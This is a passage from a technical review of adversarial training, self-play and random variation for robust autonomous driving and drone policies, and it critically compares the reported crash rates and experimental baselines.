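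In the cross-test, the returns in the ADV-0 attacker column match those that another comparison gives for the original, untuned generator, so the column evidently does not show the strongest attack. Switching to the tuned generator lowered the fully trained car's return from 44.60 to 43.47, and that of the car trained without generator updates from 41.03 to 39.01. This suggests robustness to a stronger version of the training adversary, but the cross-test did not train a new attacker against each finished car.

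Comparing the methods after equal numbers of training steps also doesn't account for ADV-0 taking longer per step. On the same computer, one million steps took 5.9 hours with ADV-0 and 4.0 hours with CAT. CAT could have trained for almost 50% more steps in the time ADV-0 needed.

The attacker that caused the most crashes was not necessarily the best one to train against. In a separate test of the attackers, the heuristic one made a replay-trained car crash in 70% of scenes, compared with 41% for ADV-0, yet training against it produced worse drivers. But the heuristic attack may have been milder in the cross-test, where cars trained on replay with the same learning algorithm crashed in only 38% of scenes. In MAD-ARL, by contrast, the attacker that caused more crashes at first was also the better one to train against.

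### How many crashes remain

After ADV-0 training, the car still crashed in about one in six ordinary scenes, each only nine seconds long. After replay training alone, it crashed in about one in five, so roughly three-quarters of those crashes remained with ADV-0. Against SAGE, the ADV-0-trained car crashed in more than a quarter of scenes.

Nearly all the ordinary scenes should be solvable, since a car that repeated the recorded drive would presumably get through. Some of the crashes may be rear-end collisions with vehicles that could not brake. The researchers also picked scenes with complex interactions, so the figure is a poor guide to crashes per mile of everyday driving. Even so, a driver with this crash rate is far from ready for real roads.

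The benefit in ordinary traffic also depended on the learning algorithm. With SAC, ADV-0 training cut the crash rate from 21.7% to 13.0%. With GRPO, it made almost no difference (18.0% and 17.7%). With TD3, CAT had a lower crash rate than ADV-0 (16.0% against 18.7%).

Each average covers 30 training runs, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the overall ranking. However, all the runs used the same 100 test scenes, and a different set could change the size of the gaps between averages.

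### Real dangerous cases and other drivers

Another test of ADV-0 used dangerous situations from real traffic. The researchers searched 500 more recordings for four kinds of scene: a collision less than 0.4 seconds away, two vehicles crossing the same spot within a second of each other, harsh braking or jerky movement, and unusual combinations of paths. These categories make up 19.2% of the recordings, or at most 96 scenes. The table gives the results when the surrounding vehicles could react.

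| Training | Scenes with a near miss | Time when only hard braking would avoid a crash | Average shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 63% | 34% | 0.99 s |
| CAT | 83% | 45% | 0.83 s |
| Heuristic adversary | 74% | 49% | 0.86 s |
| Replay only | 90% | 70% | 0.59 s |

ADV-0 clearly improved safety margins, and its cars also drove more smoothly. A near miss here means coming within half a metre or one second of a collision without hitting anything, so a car that crashes more often can record fewer near misses. Because these results do not include crash rates, they are stronger evidence of more cautious driving than of fewer accidents.

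The researchers also used ADV-0 to fine-tune two neural-network planners, PlanTF and SMART. A planner outputs a path for the next few seconds, and a separate controller steers the car along it. Averaged over the same five tests, PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. In ordinary replayed traffic, the crash rates fell much less, from 22.0% to 19.9% for PlanTF and from 25.5% to 23.0% for SMART.

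The baseline here was each planner before fine-tuning. Both planners had learned by imitating recorded driving, so some of the gain may come from the extra trial-and-error practice rather than from the adversary. The fine-tuned planners also followed the target speed less closely, which the researchers attribute to more conservative driving.

### Temperature and the limits of the theorems

A moderate temperature of 0.1 worked best among the values tested for choosing ADV-0's attacks. At a temperature near zero, the protagonist learned less, and the researchers suspect that the attacks overwhelmed it early in training. At a temperature of 5, training resembled domain randomisation. The program presumably rescaled the returns first, because on their original scale a one-point difference would make one path about 22,000 times as likely as another at a temperature of 0.1.

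ADV-0's convergence proof assumes that updates are exact and that the penalty for implausible traffic is part of the protagonist's objective. In practice, the program samples 32 paths, estimates their effects and leaves the penalty out of the protagonist's reward. None of the five long runs with ADV-0 diverged, which is encouraging but does not establish the convergence described in the proof.

A second theorem connects training to real traffic:

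return in real traffic ≥ return under attack − [√2 × γV / (1 − γ)] × √D

where γ is the discount factor, V is the highest possible value of a state and D measures how far the tuned generator has drifted from the original. The proof assumes that the original generator closely matches real traffic. Dangers that the generator cannot represent, such as a kind of vehicle it has never encountered, lie outside the guarantee.

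The guarantee is also extremely loose. With γ = 0.99, V = 50 (close to the returns in these tests) and D = 0.27 (the drift reported after 2 million training steps), the subtracted term is about 3,600. A return of 45 under attack would then guarantee only that the return in real traffic is above roughly −3,600, even though the penalty for a crash is just 10. The theorem gives a reason to keep the generator close to ordinary traffic, but it doesn't give a useful safety figure for these cars.

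### An attacker that edits paths with a vision-language model

CAT and ADV-0 can use only movements that their traffic models propose. *VILTA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead used Gemini-2.5-Flash, a general-purpose model that processes images and text. Its cars drove in the CARLA simulator among 20 vehicles on autopilot rather than in replayed traffic.

A fixed rule picks the nearest vehicle within a danger zone and assigns it a manoeuvre, such as braking suddenly if it is in front or cutting in if it is in the next lane. A simple formula generates a normal path for that vehicle, and Gemini edits the path to make it more dangerous. Further steps smooth the edited path and ensure that a real car could follow it. In 100 sampled cases, the edited paths came closer to the protagonist than the original paths did, but paths that Gemini wrote from scratch did not.

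Chen and colleagues trained a new driving policy in one town, with one attack scene for every two ordinary ones, and tested it in three towns. They compared it with CAT, which they adapted to CARLA, and with VLM-RL, which uses a vision-language model to calculate rewards and has no adversary. The table shows the crash rates averaged over the three towns.

| Policy | Under VILTA's attacks | In ordinary traffic |
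|---|---|---|
| VLM-RL | 48% | 25% |
| CAT | 57% | 29% |
| VILTA | 34% | 21% |

VILTA did best in both conditions, but it had trained on the same kind of attack used in the test. The sample also seems small, since the reported rates and spreads fit ten drives per town for each of three training runs, or 90 drives behind each rate. If so, VILTA crashed 19 times in ordinary traffic and VLM-RL 23 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CAT had far fewer collisions per kilometre in ordinary traffic than either of them, although it crashed in a larger share of its drives.

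VILTA's lead may come partly from its reward, which includes a term for keeping a safe distance from the car in front. Without that term, VILTA crashed in 60% of attack scenes and 37% of ordinary ones in the training town, compared with 57% and 23% for VLM-RL. Testing a policy trained with the same reward but no adversary would have separated the reward's effect from the adversary's.

Training with fewer attacks worked better. With one attack scene for every four, eight or sixteen ordinary ones, the crash rate under attack in the training town was 27% to 30%, compared with 50% at the original ratio. CARRL also benefited from rarer attacks.

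### Attacks that involve several cars

In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate attacks with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic traffic step by step. Their program first simulates the scene normally and identifies vehicles that repeatedly come close to colliding. A small language model filters out implausible attackers, such as parked cars that block nobody. The program then steers the diffusion model using one term that favours a collision and another that keeps the movements feasible.

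The attack can work as a chain, in which a distant car interferes with a second car and only the second car threatens the protagonist. An adversary that controls a single vehicle cannot produce this kind of danger.

On recordings from the nuScenes dataset, the method caused collisions in 60.3% of scenes, compared with 51.3% for STRIVE, the strongest alternative, and vehicles left the road far less often. Collision counts alone can mislead because they don't measure impact speed. At one attack strength, a partly learned driver called BITS crashed half as often as a rule-based lane-following planner (25.7% versus 51.4%), but its average impact speed was 19.7 metres per second, compared with 2.1 for the planner.

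Guo and colleagues retrained only the lane-following planner and compared it with its earlier version. In scenes used for tuning, failures fell by 100% under the weaker attacks and 43% under the stronger ones. In separate test scenes, they fell by 30% to 37.5%. The test results are the better guide because the scenes were new, although the attacks came from the same generator.

The study does not report how the retrained planner drove in ordinary traffic, and the planner may have become too cautious. Its mean acceleration in the test scenes reportedly fell by 98% and 131%. A fall of more than 100% means that the mean changed sign, so the car may have spent those scenes slowing down. Without arrival rates, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from driving less.

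### Finding a weakness without repairing it

In *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a driving policy from their earlier work that responded to sudden braking by the car in front. The policy had crashed in only 5% of tests. They then let the lead car and other nearby vehicles learn to interfere with it in SUMO, a traffic simulator.

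The attackers earned reward for collisions and for getting close, and lost reward when they failed to interfere. A filter removed moves that broke traffic rules. The crash rate depended heavily on the algorithm that trained the attackers:

| Attackers' learning algorithm | One attacker | Several attackers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37% | 67% |
| Graph-D3QN | 50% | 55% |
| GPPO | 52% | 70% |
| DC-GPPO | 75% | 85% |

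The same car looks twice as vulnerable to one DC-GPPO attacker as to one PPO attacker. The jump from 5% to 85% is good evidence that the policy had learned to handle simple braking and little else. However, the car may have been unable to avoid a collision even when the attackers obeyed traffic rules, particularly when several worked together.

Chen and colleagues left retraining the car against these attackers to future work, so their study provides no evidence about whether it would help.

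### A defence tested against its own training opponents

In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) first trained a car among rule-based drivers on a simulated four-lane highway. They then trained adversarial drivers against that car. Once the adversaries had finished training, they trained a more robust car among them as a defence.

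An adversary received a reward of 1 if only the protagonist crashed, 0.5 if both crashed and −1 if only the adversary crashed. This discourages reckless driving but still rewards ramming. If ramming always makes both crash, and a subtler manoeuvre either makes the protagonist crash alone or has no effect, the subtler manoeuvre has a higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than half the time.

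In 100 test runs on a three-lane highway with adversarial drivers, the robust car earned a higher average reward and lasted longer than the original. Srinivasan and colleagues used the same adversaries for training and testing, and the adversaries did not continue to learn, so the result shows only that the car learned to handle those adversaries. They report no results for the robust car in ordinary traffic.

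### The driving studies side by side

The table also includes three methods from earlier sections. Percentages are crash rates unless otherwise noted. Rates from different studies are not comparable because the studies used different scenes and attackers.

| Study | Adversary | Baseline | Test against unseen attackers | Ordinary traffic | Real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, as retested with ADV-0 | One car on the path most likely to collide | Replay training | SAGE: 30.7%, baseline 33.9% | 18.3%, baseline 20.9% | No |
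| ADV-0 | One car on a path that lowers the return | Replay training | SAGE: 26.3%, baseline 33.9% | 15.9%, baseline 20.9% | No |
| AlignADV | Generated paths that an expert can survive | Recorded traffic only | New scenes under attack: 31.4%, baseline 40.3% | 11.8%, baseline 18.7% | No |
| VILTA | One car on a path edited by Gemini | VLM-RL and CAT | None, own attacks only | 21%, baselines 25% and 29% | No |
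| Evaluation as Evolution | Several cars steered by a diffusion model | Same planner before tuning | New scenes, same generator: 30% to 37.5% fewer failures | Not reported | No |
| Chen and colleagues, emergency braking | One or more learning cars | Same car without attackers | No car retrained | 5% before the attacks | No |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Learning cars, then frozen | Car trained among rule-based drivers | None, training adversaries only | Not reported | No |
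| ARC | 25 learning lead cars | Same follower before retraining | Fresh attackers: 3%, baseline 32% | No crashes, headway unchanged | No |
| CARRL | False sensor readings at up to five moments | Six other training methods | None of a different kind | No crashes, but slower | No |

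## Comparison with random variation and self-play

Most of the driving studies compared adversarial training with replayed or rule-based traffic. Training with a partner that moved in new ways without trying to cause a crash might also have beaten that baseline. Designers can provide such a partner in two established ways, by varying the conditions at random or by training the protagonist among other learners that pursue their own goals.

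### Drawing the conditions at random

Domain randomisation trains the protagonist as usual, without a second learner. The designer picks which properties to vary and a range for each, and the program draws new values every episode or every few episodes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists common choices, including mass, friction, motor delay, sensor noise and outside pushes.

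*GzDRL* (2026) gives a small example of training with random variation, in which a quadrotor has to balance a pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physics, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times rescaled by up to 10% either way every 10 episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised physics, the first policy averaged a return of 440 and the second 643. The second had trained on this kind of variation, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform outside that range.

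Widening the range of random variation does not reliably help. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four widths, and the two widest did not consistently beat the narrower ones, even though they overlapped with the shifted test conditions. A policy that must cope with very different machines may choose only actions that are safe on all of them, so random variation can cause over-caution too.

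Caution increases the robot's average reward once the cart appears in about one episode in 300. If random placement makes the cart appear in one episode in 50, avoiding the crash saves an average of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 in reward per episode, six times what the robot loses by taking the detour, so an adversary is unnecessary. But if a crash happens only when the cart's position, speed and timing each fall within a range that covers 5% of the possible values, random draws produce that combination once in 8,000 episodes, and the robot gets more reward by ignoring it. An adversary can learn the combination and produce it repeatedly.

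Earlier results are mixed. Random variation did worse than an adversary in the Hi-QARL and PAIRED studies, but it matched the leading methods for choosing layouts in Rutherford and colleagues' experiments with robots sharing a space.

### A lunar lander under random and hostile disturbances

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing*, from October 2026, compares random and hostile disturbances within the same limits. Landing is a guidance task without other moving agents, so the results concern resistance to disturbances and not collision avoidance. Training had three stages:

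1. The lander learned to land in nominal conditions from random starting points.
2. It continued under random disturbances of increasing strength: an outside force, misaligned thrust and a loss of engine efficiency.
3. An adversary took over the same three disturbances and trained in alternation with the lander. Its reward was the final distance from the landing pad.

The researchers tested a version from each stage, with 100 simulated landings per setting. They plot the landing errors without stating their values, so the ranking is clear but not the size of the gaps. The nominal version landed reliably without disturbances but got worse as soon as they began. The version trained with random disturbances did better in most settings, but the adversary still degraded its landings without exceeding the limits it had trained under. The adversarially trained version coped better with the adversary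 and with strong disturbances, but lost some precision under mild ones.

Independent random pushes tend to cancel out, which helps explain why they did not reveal these failures. Suppose each of 100 pushes moves the lander 1 metre left or right. With independent draws, the typical drift is 10 metres, while an adversary that always pushes the same way causes a drift of 100 metres. A designer could reproduce that steady push by drawing one random direction per episode. Random draws are much less likely to produce a push that reverses just as the lander has corrected for it.

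The third version also trained for longer than the second, so some of its gain may come from the extra training. The researchers call their results preliminary and suggest mixing nominal, random and hostile episodes throughout training to recover the lost precision.

### Training among agents with their own goals

In self-play, the program places several copies of the policy in one scene and gives each a starting point and a goal. Each copy earns reward for its own progress and loses reward for collisions. The program can update one shared network from all the copies' experience, or train one copy against saved past versions. Either way, the traffic becomes more capable as the protagonist does, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum.

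A crash now penalizes both the robot and the cart. The cart has no reason to ram the robot, so the designer has less need to guard against unavoidable attacks. However, dangerous encounters become rarer as the agents improve. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* that agents with a common objective learn to cooperate, which makes their encounters repetitive and uneventful. The robot then once again meets the cart in only one of every 1,000 episodes.

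*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) counters this with variety and scale. Its simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world, all controlled by one network. Every agent draws its own reward weights for objectives such as reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and obeying red lights. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Agents can't see each other's weights, so each must cope with drivers whose intentions it doesn't know.

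The program also discards up to 80% of the training data, keeping the moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. This filtering eases the problem that dangerous situations are rare, and it doesn't require an adversary.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under 10 days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000. The policy beat the best previous results on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them or on human driving.

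The best-known figure from this work is an average of 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million kilometres, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured it among copies of the policy, all set to prioritise safety and with less noise than in training. In Waymax, where the policy drove among other drivers, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them, and attributed nearly all the rest to the simulated traffic or to scenes that began with a collision. But each scene is shorter than 100 metres, so even five avoidable collisions amount to at least one per 900 kilometres. That is more than 3,000 times the incident rate among copies of the policy, although the comparison is rough because some scenes contained sensor errors or erratic vehicles.

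### Conventions that a stranger may not share

*Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) identifies one reason why success among copies may not carry over. Two agents had to cross a 64 × 64 grid on conflicting paths. Each received a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. Although their positions were symmetrical, the agent that found the reward first learned to go straight, and the other learned to wait or step aside.

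Going straight while the other agent yields earns the most, yielding earns slightly less, and a collision is far worse than either. When one agent goes straight and the other yields, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The name "hawk-dove" comes from a model of animal conflict in which aggressive "hawks" meet "doves" that give way. Reddi and Vinnicombe did not pair agents from separate training runs, but two hawks paired this way would collide.

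Suppose the robot and the cart in the corridor example both want to pass, so both gain by choosing different sides. Some training runs will settle on the robot going left and others on it going right, and each pair will always pass without colliding. The table shows how the robot does when it leaves its training partners and meets real carts that keep left 80% of the time, with the same rewards of 1 for passing and −1 for colliding.

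| Training partner | What the robot learns | Average return among real carts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, one run | Always go right | 0.6 |
| Self-play, another run | Always go left | −0.6 |
| Adversary | Go left half the time | 0 |
| Recorded carts | Always go right | 0.6 |

Training against the adversary prevents the worst outcome, but the robot can learn which side real carts tend to take only from data about those carts.

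*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports a similar problem from an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one behind a stop line on a side road, the cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. The policies had learned to settle which car goes first without using the rule that human drivers rely on.

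The reward didn't penalize crossing a stop line, so more self-play alone might not have taught the rule. These networks were also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on far less driving. In CARLA, the cars they drove sometimes met an oncoming car while overtaking, and both cars braked and stayed there, blocking each other.

Recorded human driving can keep the conventions that agents learn in self-play close to human ones. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports collision rates below 1.5% for agents driving both among copies of themselves and among replayed human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards agents for behaving like a model trained on recorded traffic.

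### Self-play drivers in unfamiliar traffic

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested how driving policies trained by self-play handle unfamiliar traffic. They trained the policies in PufferDrive, a fast simulator, and tested each one with several kinds of traffic in 1,000 busy scenes. The score runs from 0 to 100. A drive earns points only if the car reaches its goal without leaving the road or causing a collision, and it earns more for smooth, well-centred driving.

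| Surrounding traffic | Score of the self-play driver |
|---|---|
| Its own kind | 59.5 |
| Aggressive drivers | 58.4 |
| Normal drivers | 54.1 |
| Model that imitates human driving | 48.5 |
| Rule-based drivers | 46.7 |
| Cautious drivers | 44.3 |
| Replayed human drivers | 38.8 |

Aggressive traffic was almost the easiest for the driver being tested. The three driving styles came from another policy trained by self-play, so the aggressive style may have resembled the traffic the driver had trained in. Cautious and replayed traffic may also have been harder for other reasons, since cautious drivers tend to block the way and replayed drivers can't react. Still, the ranking suggests that unfamiliar behaviour can matter more than aggression.

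More training did not solve the problem. Over 100 billion steps, the policy's at-fault collision rate stayed near zero when it drove among copies of itself and about ten times as high among rule-based vehicles. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's randomised reward weights with narrowing this gap, but the policy in the table was trained without this randomisation.

None of these drivers had learned to make the protagonist crash, so the benchmark doesn't replace a test with newly trained attackers, like those Gleave and colleagues used to beat humanoids trained by self-play. No one appears to have run that test on a driving policy trained at Gigaflow's scale.

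### Drone racing against a league

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested self-play on real drones, which raced round a 75-metre track with seven gates at over 22 metres per second. Each learner trained against a *league*, a varied collection of saved opponents. Three-quarters of the time, the opponents were its own past versions, with recent ones chosen more often. Otherwise they came from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these had learned to fly alone and ignored other drones, and the other 16 came from groups of four drones that had trained together.

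The policy learned entirely in simulation, in about 27 hours on one graphics processor. It then raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The table shows the average share of a three-lap race completed before a crash.

| Race | League policy | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% | 100% |
| One drone against Schaepper (5 races) | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper (4 races) | 92% | 58% |

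Schaepper usually trailed and took more risks to catch up. The comparison also favoured the drones, which received everyone's position from a motion-capture system while Schaepper flew by onboard camera. Nine races are too few to estimate safety around people precisely.

There is much more evidence from simulation. In races among copies of the same policy, with one to eight drones, the average crash rate was 23.3% for the league policy and 78.0% for policies trained alone. Geles and colleagues describe this as a reduction of more than 50%; calculated from the two rates, it is about 70%. But the policies trained alone could not observe their opponents, so part of the gap comes from that limitation rather than from the choice of training partner.

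The groups of four that trained together and could see one another are a more informative baseline. They avoided nearly all collisions within the group by taking complementary lines round the track. But when each policy raced copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the race, compared with about 90% for the league policy, so the convention problem also occurs in a much harder task.

Training with the league also worked better than training against past versions alone, especially in crowded races, although the completion rate still fell to 56% with eight drones. The reckless solo policies may have helped, since they create danger without being trained to. Geles and colleagues did not train a version against an adversary, so their experiment cannot show whether hostile opponents would have helped more.

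### Speed of discovery against realism

The strongest argument for training against an adversary is that it can produce a particular danger quickly. If a dangerous merge happens once per million kilometres of self-play, Gigaflow's whole training run contains about 1,600 examples. An adversary that causes such a merge in half of all episodes produces that many in 3,200 episodes. It can also cause failures that no self-interested driver would, though some of those may never happen on a real road.

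Self-interested partners let the protagonist practise negotiation, because they merge, yield and overtake to reach their own destinations and respond to what the protagonist does. An adversary that always tries to cause a collision gives the protagonist little chance to learn when another driver will make room.

Self-play drivers have their own goals, but this evidently isn't enough to make them drive like people, so the claim that self-play resembles real traffic needs qualification. On a 0-to-1 measure of realism in busy scenes, Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play drivers scored 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as simple rule-based vehicles at 0.67. A model that imitates human driving scored 0.74, and real recordings scored 0.80.

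### Making the attacker solve its own scenes

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues compared self-play, adversarial training and a mixture of the two. In their mixture, a teacher controls some cars in a scene and tries to make the student's cars crash. The teacher must also drive the student's cars through the same scene safely, while the attacking cars make the same moves. Its reward is roughly

student's crashes − teacher's own crashes + realism.

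As in PAIRED, an unavoidable crash earns nothing, because the teacher crashes too. The realism term keeps the driving close to recorded traffic.

The test covered ordinary highway driving and more than 100 hand-designed dangerous highway scenes that none of the methods had trained on. For ordinary driving, the last column shows how far the cars ended up from their recorded positions.

| Training | Collisions, dangerous scenes | Collisions, ordinary highway | Final distance from recording |
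|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded driving | 40.4% | 1.9% | 5.7 m |
| Self-play | 13.7% | 1.0% | 20.2 m |
| Adversarial | 12.7% | 1.4% | 5.8 m |
| Mixture | 8.2% | 0.0% | 5.8 m |

Agents trained by self-play and agents trained against an adversary were almost equally safe in the dangerous scenes. The self-play agents drove much less like humans, but they were optimising a hand-written reward, while the adversarial method stayed close to recorded human driving. The difference in driving style may be due more to the human data than to the adversary.

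Removing the requirement that the teacher solve its own scenes lowered the student's collision rate in dangerous scenes from 8.8% to 2.1%. But its collision rate on the ordinary highway rose from zero to 1.8%, because the student had learned to make extreme and unnecessary evasive manoeuvres.

The trained teacher also generated practice scenes for two complete driving systems that used laser sensors. One had no collisions in the dangerous scenes, compared with a collision rate of 6.2% after training on the adversarial method's scenes. The other also stopped colliding, but it travelled only 300 metres per ordinary highway scene instead of about 460, which suggests that even solvable attacks can make a driver overly cautious.

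### Protecting ordinary driving while adding attacks

*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model of normal traffic and trains it to attack when the program marks one or two cars as attackers. It then freezes this model and trains the driving policy against it. The policy also practises in normal traffic, where it gets a penalty if it drives worse than the original policy or behaves very differently from it.

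The table shows scores out of 100 on hard and randomly chosen scenes from nuPlan, along with computing time relative to the main method.

| Training | Hard scenes | Random scenes | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training without attacks | 77.5 | 90.0 | 0.62 |
| Both sides updated in alternation | 78.3 | 89.3 | 2.35 |
| Attackers trained first, then frozen | 80.1 | 90.7 | 1.00 |

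Alternating updates took more than twice as much compute, and one of the three runs failed. Without the protection for ordinary driving, the frozen-attacker method scored 80.2 on hard scenes but only 88.6 on random ones. The protection therefore preserved normal performance while barely lowering scores on hard scenes. These benchmarks do not include new attackers.

### What an equal budget would have to match

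Nie and colleagues report computing time but do not compare hostile partners with self-interested ones. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues compare the two using the same inputs, network design and vehicle dynamics, but this does not ensure equal computing budgets. *DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play gave no consistent advantage over training one car among replayed and rule-based vehicles, even though the self-play versions had 4,800 updates and the baseline had 2,400. Neither the self-play versions nor the baseline faced a trained adversary.

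There is no settled definition of an equal amount of training for this comparison. In self-play with 150 agents, each simulated second gives the shared policy 150 seconds of experience. With one protagonist and one adversary, each policy gets one second. Matching simulated time therefore favours self-play, while matching the protagonist's own experience leaves out the computation used to train the adversary. Total computing time, including any preparation and tuning, is probably the fairest measure.

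None of these studies runs the full experiment needed to compare the methods decisively. That experiment would train the same network with the same computing time using random variation, self-play, an adversary and a mixture, then test each version in ordinary traffic, among unfamiliar drivers and against new adversaries.
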